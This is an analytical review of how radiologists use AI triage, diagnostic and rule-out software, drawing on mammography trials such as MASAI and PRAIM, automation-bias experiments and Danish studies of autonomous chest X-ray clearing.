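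Vivek Bansal, a neuroradiologist at Radiology Partners, said in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* that finding a blocked branch requires scrolling up and down through the slices and tracing tiny vessels one by one. That is hard to do on a smartphone in a bright room while the patient is losing brain cells by the minute. Bansal added that stroke specialists know the vessels well but may not examine CT images as closely as the images they take in the operating suite.

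Alerts are wrong often enough for this to matter. In the hospital series with the 5-minute processing time, 23% of positive results were false, and about half of these came from narrowed, diseased arteries. A false alert probably does limited harm, because a specialist who proceeds to catheter treatment sees the vessels again in the operating suite, but a missed occlusion gets no such check if the team has come to treat the phone alert as its test for stroke.

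The same false alarm is less risky if a radiologist receives it. In the hospital that Seyam and colleagues studied, alerts appeared only on radiologists' workstations. Almost three in ten were wrong, often because the software had flagged traces of earlier surgery or an old stroke. The radiologists recognised most of these easily.

There is little direct evidence on this first source of error. The FDA and the ACR describe what could go wrong, but neither reports how often stroke teams act before the scan is read or what happens to those patients.

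### Relaxing on unflagged scans

A radiologist who knows that disease is rare in a group of scans may miss more of it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this with mammograms. Over nine months, they added 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases to a hospital's screening work, and 14 breast radiologists read them unknowingly. Cancer was present in about 1% of the mammograms in that period. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half were cancers.

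The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), though that difference could be chance. This pattern suggests that readers demand stronger evidence when disease is rare, rather than simply seeing less. The settings differed in more than prevalence, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything.

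A newer comparison, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, supports the same conclusion. Radiologists in ordinary screening had flagged 64% of the cancers in a set of 758 examinations. When other radiologists read the same examinations as a test set in which half the cases were cancers, they flagged 84% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women, compared with 96% in ordinary screening.

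The two lists that triage software creates, with disease in 49% of flagged scans and 0.6% of unflagged ones, resemble the two conditions in the experiment by Evans and colleagues. If the experiment's miss rates of 12% and 30% applied to these lists, radiologists would miss about 11 of the 95 diseased scans that the software flagged and 1 or 2 of the 5 it did not, around 13 in all. Without the software, at a prevalence of 10%, the miss rate would presumably lie between those two, so they would miss between 12 and 30 of the same 100 diseased scans. On these rough numbers, sorting could reduce total misses even though it makes radiologists less suspicious of unflagged scans.

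That is a problem for the view that the extra information must do harm. But the estimate is based on the assumption that the software's 5 misses are of ordinary difficulty, and they may well be hard for people too. It also covers only the disease that the software looks for. If the haemorrhage software does not flag a head scan, that gives a radiologist no good reason to check it less carefully for a tumour.

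*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports eye-tracking work showing that mammogram readers search less when diagnostic software misses a cancer. But no one told the readers that software had cleared a case, and triage software gives its users less to rely on than diagnostic software does.

The best hospital test with actual triage flags found no loss of sensitivity. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,716 head scans that radiologists read without the software with 6,238 that they read later with it. A pop-up window alerted them to each positive result. Sensitivity was 98.6% without the software and 98.9% with it. Specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%, or about 5 more false positives per 1,000 scans without a haemorrhage. Some radiologists may have accepted the software's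 false alarms, but the study was not randomised, and other changes between the two periods could also explain the drop.

This result could hide a rise in missed haemorrhages on unflagged scans. If the software misses 10% of haemorrhages, and radiologists become twice as likely to miss those, at 2.8% instead of 1.4%, overall sensitivity would fall by only 0.14 percentage points. The reference standard could also hide these misses. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage*, the expert panel mainly re-examined scans on which the software and the report disagreed, so it would seldom have checked scans where both missed a haemorrhage.

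A larger study at Northwell Health, a hospital group, also doesn't show how many blood clots the radiologists and the software both missed. The radiologists had Aidoc's triage flags when they read 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that they agreed with the software in 97.8% of cases. Where they disagreed, expert readers sided with the radiologists 88.7% of the time, according to Respiratory Therapy. Radiologists rightly overruled the software on more than 600 scans, so they were clearly not following it blindly. To estimate how many clots both missed, the hospitals would need to have independent readers check a random sample of the scans on which both found nothing, or follow up those patients.

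Seyam and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security", which would matter because the software missed 7 of 31 acute subarachnoid haemorrhages and 33 of 107 subdural ones. But the study again used radiologists' reports as the standard of truth, so the warning is a judgement about risk rather than a measured effect.

### Stopping once the flagged finding is confirmed

A correct flag can also contribute to an error. For example, a radiologist may find the haemorrhage that a scan was flagged for and overlook a second abnormality. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, and *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* lists it among the known causes of diagnostic error. Triage software might make it worse by directing the radiologist to look for one finding. Improving the algorithm would not help, because the flag was already correct.

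No one appears to have tested whether triage flags have this effect. A direct experiment would use scans with two abnormalities, only one of which the software is designed to detect, and compare how often radiologists report the other with and without the flag. The flag could make them report it less often or more often, since US triage devices are not allowed to mark the location of a suspected abnormality, and a radiologist searching for it may find the second one.

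### Labels, training and hidden flags

Defenders of triage AI can reply that this is misuse, which hospitals can prevent. Better labels are the easiest remedy. Naming the arteries that a product assesses, as Viz.ai's 2022 clearance does, is useful to a stroke team. The general statement that a device is for triage only has worked less well, since the FDA had to repeat it to providers four years after the first product arrived. A warning on the phone itself might work better than one in the instructions, but a flag would still raise a patient's chance of disease from 10% to 49%.

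Training can teach clinicians when a particular tool tends to fail. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by Knowable Magazine, more than a quarter of physicians had received no training about AI, and 11% had received a lot. But training may not reduce the low-prevalence effect, since the mammogram readers were specialists with 5 to 30 years of experience. Evans and colleagues mention that showing people a burst of high-prevalence images before a low-prevalence search has worked in the laboratory. A radiologist who reads the flagged scans before the rest unintentionally follows a similar sequence.

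Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests in the same article that departments monitor how often each radiologist agrees with the software, and talk to anyone who accepts 99 results in 100 from a tool that is 95% accurate. This would catch a radiologist who accepts every flag, but it would hardly detect one who reads unflagged scans less carefully. In the 1,000-scan example, a perfect reader agrees with the software on 896 scans, and a reader who overlooks all 5 cases the software missed agrees on 901.

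For reading lists, the most promising remedy is to hide the flag from the radiologist. The software moves the scan up the list, but the radiologist does not know why. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes a study in which radiologists were unaware that software had reordered their head scans. The median time to a report on flagged non-urgent scans was 19 minutes, compared with 512 minutes without the reordering.

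The visible flag may not shorten waits. O'Neill and colleagues tried a haemorrhage detector as a pop-up, then as a mark on the reading list, and finally to reorder the list. Only the reordering shortened waits, according to Radiology Business' *Artificial intelligence prioritizes radiologists' CT work list, reducing turnaround and wait times*. Savage and colleagues also found that a pop-up saved no time. For a department that wants only faster reading, a visible flag therefore seems to add some risk of bias with little benefit. Even if the flag is hidden, radiologists might guess why a routine outpatient scan is at the top of the list, and no study has yet compared their accuracy with hidden and visible flags.

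Stroke alerts are harder to hide, because the software's purpose is to message the specialist. Seyam and colleagues propose that a radiologist confirm a critical finding before the software notifies other teams. This would prevent an alert from leading to treatment before a radiologist has read the scan. In the department of the earlier example, at a load of 0.8, a flagged scan waits about 2 minutes and takes 10 to read, so confirmation would use up roughly 12 of the 27 minutes that the alert saves. That delay seems reasonable where a radiologist is on duty. Where none is, the hospital would lose the early alert when it has no quick alternative.

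Hiding the flag has a drawback for radiologists too, because they sometimes need the information. In a study by Topff and colleagues, cited in Endovascular Today's *Revolutionizing Pulmonary Embolism Care*, radiologists reading scans taken for other reasons missed 44.8% of pulmonary embolisms without AI and 2.6% with it. A department that hid the flag until the report was written would lose that help during the reading, but could recover some of it by showing the result afterwards as a check on the report.

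## The view that the gain lies in what AI helps the reader find

Supporters of diagnostic AI expect more from it than from triage AI because, by pointing to a tumour, it gives the radiologist a chance to catch one they would have overlooked. Triage AI can get a scan opened sooner, but that does not help if the radiologist then misses the tumour.

The gain depends on how often the software flags disease that radiologists miss and how often they accept those flags. In the example of 1,000 scans, radiologists working alone might miss 20 of the 100 diseased ones. If the software's errors were unrelated to theirs, it would flag 19 of those 20, and radiologists who accepted half of these flags would find 9 or 10 more cases. In practice the software would probably flag fewer than 19, because faint tumours are hard for both to detect. The radiologists would also have to distinguish those flags from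 99 false alarms.

Breast screening leaves room for such corrections. Some women develop an interval cancer, which is found between screening rounds after a mammogram that looked normal. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite reviews in which about 20–30% of interval cancers had already shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the software gave its top score of 10 to about 45% of interval cancers in Norwegian data. That score is weak evidence on its own, because about one mammogram in ten receives it and well under one mammogram in a hundred shows cancer.

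### Marks, scores and prompts

Besides marks and scores, diagnostic AI can give a second-look prompt, which appears only when a radiologist is about to clear a scan that the software rates as highly suspicious. The radiologist then keeps or changes the verdict.

The radiologist has to judge each of these outputs because most are false alarms. Among the first 40,000 women whose mammograms the software analysed in Lång and colleagues' study, 9,226 had scores high enough for it to mark their images, and radiologists found cancer in 238 of them, about one in 39. Recalling all 9,226 for further tests would have overwhelmed the clinic.

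Earlier software had a worse form of this problem. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, note that the detection programs of the early 2000s produced many false marks and, in a large analysis of community practice, did not improve accuracy. A 2008 trial reviewed in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* had more favorable results. One reader with the software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers without it found 7.06, but the single reader recalled 3.9% of the women, compared with 3.4% for the pair.

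Newer software does better in laboratory tests, although it helps readers only modestly. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites one multi-reader study in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. Reading time hardly changed.

### More cancers from fewer readings in Sweden

The best evidence from real screening comes from MASAI, a trial in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe what the software did in the AI group:

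- It scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a 10.
- Radiologists saw the score before they started reading.
- Mammograms scored 8 or higher also came with marks, which stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading.
- The riskiest 1% carried a special label, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

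Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results, on interval cancers, in their 2026 paper *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
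| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings and about as many false alarms. According to Hernström and colleagues, the additional invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never cause harm, so finding more of them can lead to overdiagnosis and needless treatment. About half of the 23 were high-grade, and the number of lowest-grade cancers did not increase, which is somewhat reassuring about overdiagnosis.

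The interval-cancer result is weaker than the detection result. Gommers and colleagues aimed to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the interval-cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This meets the target but doesn't show that AI made interval cancers rarer.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. In total, there were 420 cancers with AI and 355 without. Randomisation should have produced two groups with about the same number of tumours, and a gap of 65 is larger than chance would usually produce. Without AI, many of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced at the next screening round or later, and some might never have surfaced.

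Any extra cancer found at screening, even a harmless one, also raises sensitivity, which is calculated here as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If all 65 are left out, sensitivity with AI falls from 80.5% to about 77% (273 of 355). That is still higher than the 73.8% without AI, but the improvement is less than half as large.

In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026) say that the small, node-negative tumours found in the MASAI trial suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that no MASAI analysis had overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an endpoint, and concludes that the effect on both is unknown. Sánchez's position seems safer until the women in the trial have gone through further screening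 rounds.

MASAI can't show which part of the procedure found the extra cancers. Dropping the second reading for most women should, if anything, have lowered detection, so the gain presumably came from the scores, the marks, the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%, or some combination. The trial didn't test any of these separately.

The scores may have contributed a good deal to the gain. Lång and colleagues write that they designed the procedure to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces. They deliberately used the prevalence effect that Evans and colleagues measured, hoping to reduce misses among high-risk mammograms and false alarms among low-risk ones. In the first 40,000 women, radiologists found cancer in about one in 14 mammograms scored 10 and about one in 5,000 scored 1 to 7. A score that sorts mammograms this sharply works partly like a triage flag, so MASAI is not a pure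 test of diagnostic AI.

The same caution applies to the false alarm figures. Their stability suggests radiologists did not simply accept what the software marked. In the interim data, they recalled only 189 of the 490 women in the extra-high-risk group, despite the instruction. But one reader raises fewer false alarms than two, so the software's marks could have added false alarms while dropping the second reading removed others.

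### The prompt and the "normal" label in Germany

PRAIM, an observational study in the German screening programme, makes it easier to trace the gain to one function. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with AI. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer.

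The viewer had two functions. It labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal" in the reading list, and it had a second-look prompt, which the researchers call a safety net. The radiologist first read the mammogram without marks. If they judged it unsuspicious and the software rated it as highly suspicious, an alert opened and showed the place. The numbers at each step in the AI group were:

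| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| Software rated the mammogram as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged it unsuspicious, and the prompt appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

About one prompt in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women recalled after a prompt, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

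After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a gain of 1.0 per 1,000. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. This figure and the gain come from different calculations, but they are close enough to suggest that the prompt accounts for most of the gain.

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is true only where the other radiologist would also have judged the mammogram normal, since one suspicious reading is enough to send a case to a consensus conference. It is also unclear how many of the women benefited. Of the 204 cancers, 142 were invasive, but in the adjusted comparison of the two groups, in situ cancers made up 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000. The increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance.

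The results for the "normal" label are less reassuring. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms with this label, which shows that they did not treat it as final. But in the control group, radiologists found 25 among 107,164 mammograms that the software had also rated normal. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36.

Automation bias could explain the gap of 16 cancers if radiologists relaxed when they saw the label. They spent a median of 16 seconds on labelled mammograms and 30 on those with neither a label nor an alert. But they sent about the same share of normal-rated mammograms to a consensus conference as the control group did (5.2% and 5.1%) and recalled slightly more of the women, which doesn't look like carelessness. The gap is also only just larger than chance would explain, and the two sets of mammograms may have differed in other ways.

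The two groups may have differed because radiologists could see the "normal" label in the reading list before they chose a viewer. Some read the mammograms labelled normal with AI and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. The control group therefore received more than its share of suspicious mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to cases that were about equally likely to be in either group. Their checks support the correction, including a placebo analysis that found no effect where none should exist. Still, statistical adjustment is not as good as randomisation, and some of the authors worked for the manufacturer.

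Even if the label did lead readers to miss 16 cancers, the viewer as a whole would have helped them find far more cancers than it made them miss. But these two effects would have come from different functions, and a programme could keep the prompt without the label.

### One reader, before and after

AI-STREAM, a prospective study of about 24,500 women in South Korea that Ciurescu and colleagues include in their review, isolates the diagnostic function better than either of the European studies. One radiologist read each mammogram, first without the software and then with it, and the software did not remove any readings or sort women into groups. With the software, the detection rate rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, about 17 additional cancers, and the recall rate did not change significantly.

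The comparison has two weaknesses. Anyone who looks at an image a second time may notice something new, with or without the software's marks. A radiologist who knows the software's result is coming may also search less thoroughly on the first pass, which would make the software seem more useful than it is.

| Study | Comparison | Cancers per 1,000 without and with AI | What can take the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
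| MASAI | Randomised groups | 5.0 and 6.4 | Scores, marks and recall instruction together |
| PRAIM | Radiologists' choice, adjusted | 5.7 and 6.7 | Mostly the second-look prompt |
| AI-STREAM | Same reader before and after | 5.01 and 5.70 | Marks and scores, plus the second look itself |

Detection was higher with AI in all three studies, despite their different software, countries and designs, but the size of the gain is less certain. When Ciurescu and colleagues pooled the three randomised or paired prospective trials they found, detection was 13% higher with AI, with a confidence interval from 17% lower to 55% higher. Five non-randomised studies gave a larger and more precise estimate, a gain of 22%. Ciurescu and colleagues warn that confounding would be expected to produce this pattern, and they treat MASAI as the main reference point.

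The gain sometimes comes with extra recalls. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that in one programme that adopted AI support, detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 per 1,000 and recalls rose from 5.4% to 6.1%. That is about 3 more cancers found and 4 more false alarms per 1,000 women. Many programmes would accept that trade-off, but it is less favourable than the one in Sweden.

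### When the advice is wrong

Trials measure how many cancers radiologists find with AI, but they are less suited to showing what happens on scans where the software is wrong. Researchers have studied those cases in experiments with planted errors.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

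| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct and a large one when it was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists then got more than half of the grades wrong. (A wrong grade is not necessarily a missed cancer, because neighbouring grades can lead to the same decision.)

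In a similar experiment, nine radiologists checked 20 scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, bulges in a vessel wall that can burst (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*). Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark, typically on a harmless loop or widening of a vessel.

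The three least experienced radiologists were confident that the falsely marked vessels were clear in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in only 7 of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI 9 times without the software and 21 times with it. The moderately experienced radiologists changed less, and the change was not significant. The three most experienced gave the confident "clear" rating equally often with and without the software.

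But the marks also helped the beginners most. They found 69% of the aneurysms without the software and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but the sample was so small that the drop could be due to chance. For all nine radiologists together, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. Because Kim and colleagues chose scans on which the software had marked something, their experiment tested how readers respond to false alarms and couldn't show how they behave when the software misses an aneurysm.

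Language models can mislead physicians too. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 physicians into two groups and gave them six written cases with advice from a chatbot. One group got sound advice, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%, although all had completed a course on using AI critically. The scores don't show how the physicians would have done without advice, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of sound advice rather than harm from the errors.

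Dratsch and colleagues' figures have the same limitation, since they compare right advice with wrong advice rather than with no advice. A fall in accuracy after wrong advice also does not prove automation bias. In the example of the faint shadow, even a radiologist who weighed the evidence perfectly would miss the disease on the few scans that the software wrongly left unflagged. To show that radiologists trust the software too much, researchers have to find that radiologists do worse overall with it than they would if they weighed its output properly.

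Some evidence suggests the opposite problem, that clinicians rely on AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians evidently did not use most of the help it could have given. People in the same department may dismiss good advice in one case and follow bad advice in another.

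### Why the experiments may overstate the harm

The experiments contain far more wrong advice than a good product gives. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in their main set wrong. At that rate, the table implies that the inexperienced radiologists would grade about 62% of mammograms correctly. If only 5% of the suggestions were wrong and the radiologists reacted the same way, they would grade about 77% correctly. For the very experienced radiologists, the figures would be 71% and 80%.

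In the aneurysm experiment, every scan without an aneurysm carried a false mark, since the other ten scans all showed a real aneurysm. The beginners' fall in specificity, from 81% to 66%, therefore applies only to falsely marked scans. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence of aneurysms at about 2%, so 1,000 patients would include 20 with an aneurysm and 980 without. With the software, the beginners would find about 6 more of the 20. If all 980 healthy scans carried a false mark, they would also raise about 147 more false alarms. If we assume that only one healthy scan in ten did, the increase would be about 15. That would be a much better result, though it is debatable whether finding 6 more aneurysms justifies 15 more false alarms, since many aneurysms never burst.

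Laboratory readers also know that no patient depends on them, and they decide alone. In PRAIM, by contrast, a radiologist who wrongly accepted a prompt sent the case to a conference of colleagues, and only about half of the accepted prompts ended in a recall. Kim and colleagues first showed their readers five correct examples to build trust, and Dratsch and colleagues made their first ten suggestions correct for the same reason. This may have made the readers more trusting than they would be at work, although months of using an accurate product could build the same trust.

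This last point is a reason to doubt that rare errors are harmless. The 5% calculation assumes that a radiologist reacts to a wrong mark the same way whether such marks are common or rare. A radiologist who has seen the software be right several hundred times in a row may check the next result less carefully than a volunteer who has noticed a few mistakes that afternoon. In that case, the total harm would still be smaller than in the laboratory, but each wrong mark would do more damage. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

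### Reading first and seeing the AI second

Many designers try to limit the harm by having the radiologist reach a verdict before seeing the software's result. This is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first information one receives. In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical radiologist who notices faint spikes at the edge of a lump, sees that the software rates it as low risk, and reports it as benign. A radiologist who had already recorded the suspicion would have to change their own verdict to make the same mistake.

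The results fit this reasoning. Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the marks first, and the beginners followed false ones. In MASAI, PRAIM and AI-STREAM, radiologists read the image before they saw any marks, and recalls did not rise significantly. Eisemann and colleagues say that showing the prompt late limits automation bias. But the screening studies also involved mostly experienced radiologists and software with few glaring errors, either of which could explain the difference. None of these studies isolated the effect of order by giving the same readers the same advice in both orders.

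Only AI-STREAM withheld all of the software's output until the radiologist had finished reading. Before looking at the image, radiologists in MASAI knew the risk score and those in PRAIM could see the "normal" label. If that label made radiologists in PRAIM miss cancers, withholding the marks would not have prevented this, because the label was already visible.

The order affects each type of error differently. A prompt like the one in PRAIM appears only after a radiologist has judged a mammogram normal, so it can add a false alarm but can't lead the radiologist to dismiss a tumour they have already found. It doesn't help when both the radiologist and the software miss a tumour, and it might add to those misses if radiologists come to rely on the alert and search less carefully. Eisemann and colleagues could not use reading times to check for this because they could measure them only in the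 AI group.

Radiologists who read the images before seeing the software's marks also lose the time that the marks can save. In the aneurysm experiment, radiologists read about a quarter faster when they started from the marks. Reviewing the software's result after a full reading adds a step. A screening programme can manage the extra step, since a prompt appeared for fewer than one woman in 100 in PRAIM's AI group, but a hospital that bought the software to speed up its radiologists may not want it.

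A stricter version keeps the software's result from the individual readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an analysis from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the software's score exceeded a threshold, the case went to the consensus conference even when both radiologists had passed it. This arrangement found more cancers than conventional double reading. The software's result can't influence the first two readings of that case, though the people at the conference still have to decide whether to believe it.

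A reader who has already committed to a verdict may also reject good advice. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 prompts they saw. Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know whether the radiologists were right to do so or missed cancers that could have been treated earlier. They plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

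## The view that AI should settle some cases alone

The radiologists in PRAIM had to decide at each prompt whether to believe the software or their own reading. Some researchers would instead let the software settle certain cases alone, in practice those it classifies as normal.

Software that settles cases alone is diagnosing patients, not just sorting scans. In the example of 1,000 scans, rule-out would save the hospital 806 readings, more than any other use of the software could. But the software missed disease in 5 patients. Triage would have made them wait about 9 minutes longer, while rule-out would give them a normal result with no later check, so their disease would be found only if symptoms or another scan revealed it.

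### Separating the roles

Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, and Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, argued in a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology* for dividing the work between radiologists and AI. They object to shared reading, in which the radiologist and the software assess the same scan and the radiologist combines the two opinions. They say it leads to both automation bias and what they call automation neglect, the opposite error of dismissing the software when it is right. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* quotes Rajpurkar describing radiologists as "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it".

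One person can make both errors because a radiologist looking at a single scan rarely knows which of the two opinions is better. Rajpurkar and Topol therefore want to give the software and the radiologist separate work, and they offer three models:

- AI first: the software does the opening part of the job, such as gathering the history from the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
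- Doctor first: the radiologist starts with the scan, and the software drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- Case allocation: the software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest. A screening program could clear normal results and pass on only the abnormal ones.

Case allocation is the only model that takes scans away from human readers, and Rajpurkar finds it the most promising, according to Radiology Today. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* mentions that he co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which gives him a commercial interest in the field.

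The premise that shared reading fails is partly right. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI advice too little weight, and Dratsch and colleagues found that they followed bad advice. But shared reading raised cancer detection in MASAI, PRAIM and AI-STREAM. When AI settles some cases alone, whoever sets the threshold must decide how far to trust the software, instead of the radiologist at the screen. That person can study thousands of past scans before deciding, which seems a better position than judging one mark in a few seconds. But a badly chosen threshold affects every scan.

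### Normal chest X-rays in Denmark

Chest X-rays are an obvious candidate for rule-out because hospitals take many of them and a large share are normal. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial program on the X-rays of 1,529 adults at four hospitals in the Danish capital region. The program, which AuntMinnie identifies as Oxipit's ChestLink, clears a scan only when it classifies it as normal with high confidence. Three chest radiologists decided what each X-ray showed, and the researchers compared the radiologists' findings with the software's output and the original hospital reports.

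| | Software | Hospital reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scans recognised | 99.1% (1,090 of 1,100) | 72.3% (779 of 1,078) |
| Critical scans recognised | 99.8% (616 of 617) | 93.5% (558 of 597) |

The one critical scan that the software cleared showed a faint patch of pneumonia, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

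The software saved little work. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal scans, and those 120 made up 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study. Among outpatients, it cleared 11.6% of X-rays, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*.

Comparing the software's 99% sensitivity with the reports' 72% is the wrong way to judge rule-out, because rule-out changes only what happens to the scans the software clears. A radiologist still reads each flagged scan as before and may still miss the finding. The software cleared 130 scans, of which 120 were normal and 10 were abnormal. The loss is the number of those 10 that a radiologist would have reported. At the reports' average sensitivity that would be about 7, but the true number was probably lower, since abnormal scans that the software misses tend to be subtle. Some of the reports' "misses" may also have been findings that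 the radiologist saw but thought too trivial to mention, which would help explain why the gap in sensitivity is so much narrower for critical scans.

### What higher sensitivity costs

A later Danish study led by Plesner, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), measured the trade-off between safety and saving on 1,961 X-rays. Rule-out removes every unflagged scan, diseased or healthy, so the share removed is

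π(1 − Se) + (1 − π)Sp

In this study π was 62.8%, because the researchers counted every notable finding as abnormal and many of the patients were elderly. At a sensitivity of 98%, the software's specificity was 52.7%, so the share removed was

0.628 × 0.02 + 0.372 × 0.527 = 0.209

The same calculation at the three settings in the study gives these numbers per 1,000 scans:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans removed | Abnormal scans among them |
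|---|---|---|---|
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 209 | 13 |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 182 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 92 | fewer than 1 |

Raising sensitivity from 98% to 99% requires radiologists to read 27 more scans, about 6 of them abnormal, or roughly 4 extra readings for each abnormal scan recovered. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% requires 90 more readings and recovers slightly fewer abnormal scans, at about 16 readings each. The last abnormal scans look the most like normal scans, so a threshold strict enough to catch them also sends many normal ones to radiologists.

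Rule-out removes more scans where disease is rarer. If only 10% of the scans were abnormal and the software were just as accurate, the 99% setting would remove 425 scans in 1,000, including one abnormal scan. Disease rates among real outpatients fall somewhere in between. In *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* (2024), about 71% of 14,057 outpatient X-rays showed no disease that needed action. The software correctly cleared 20.6% of all X-rays and wrongly cleared another 0.3%. It missed significant findings in 0.06%, or about 8 patients, and missed no critical findings.

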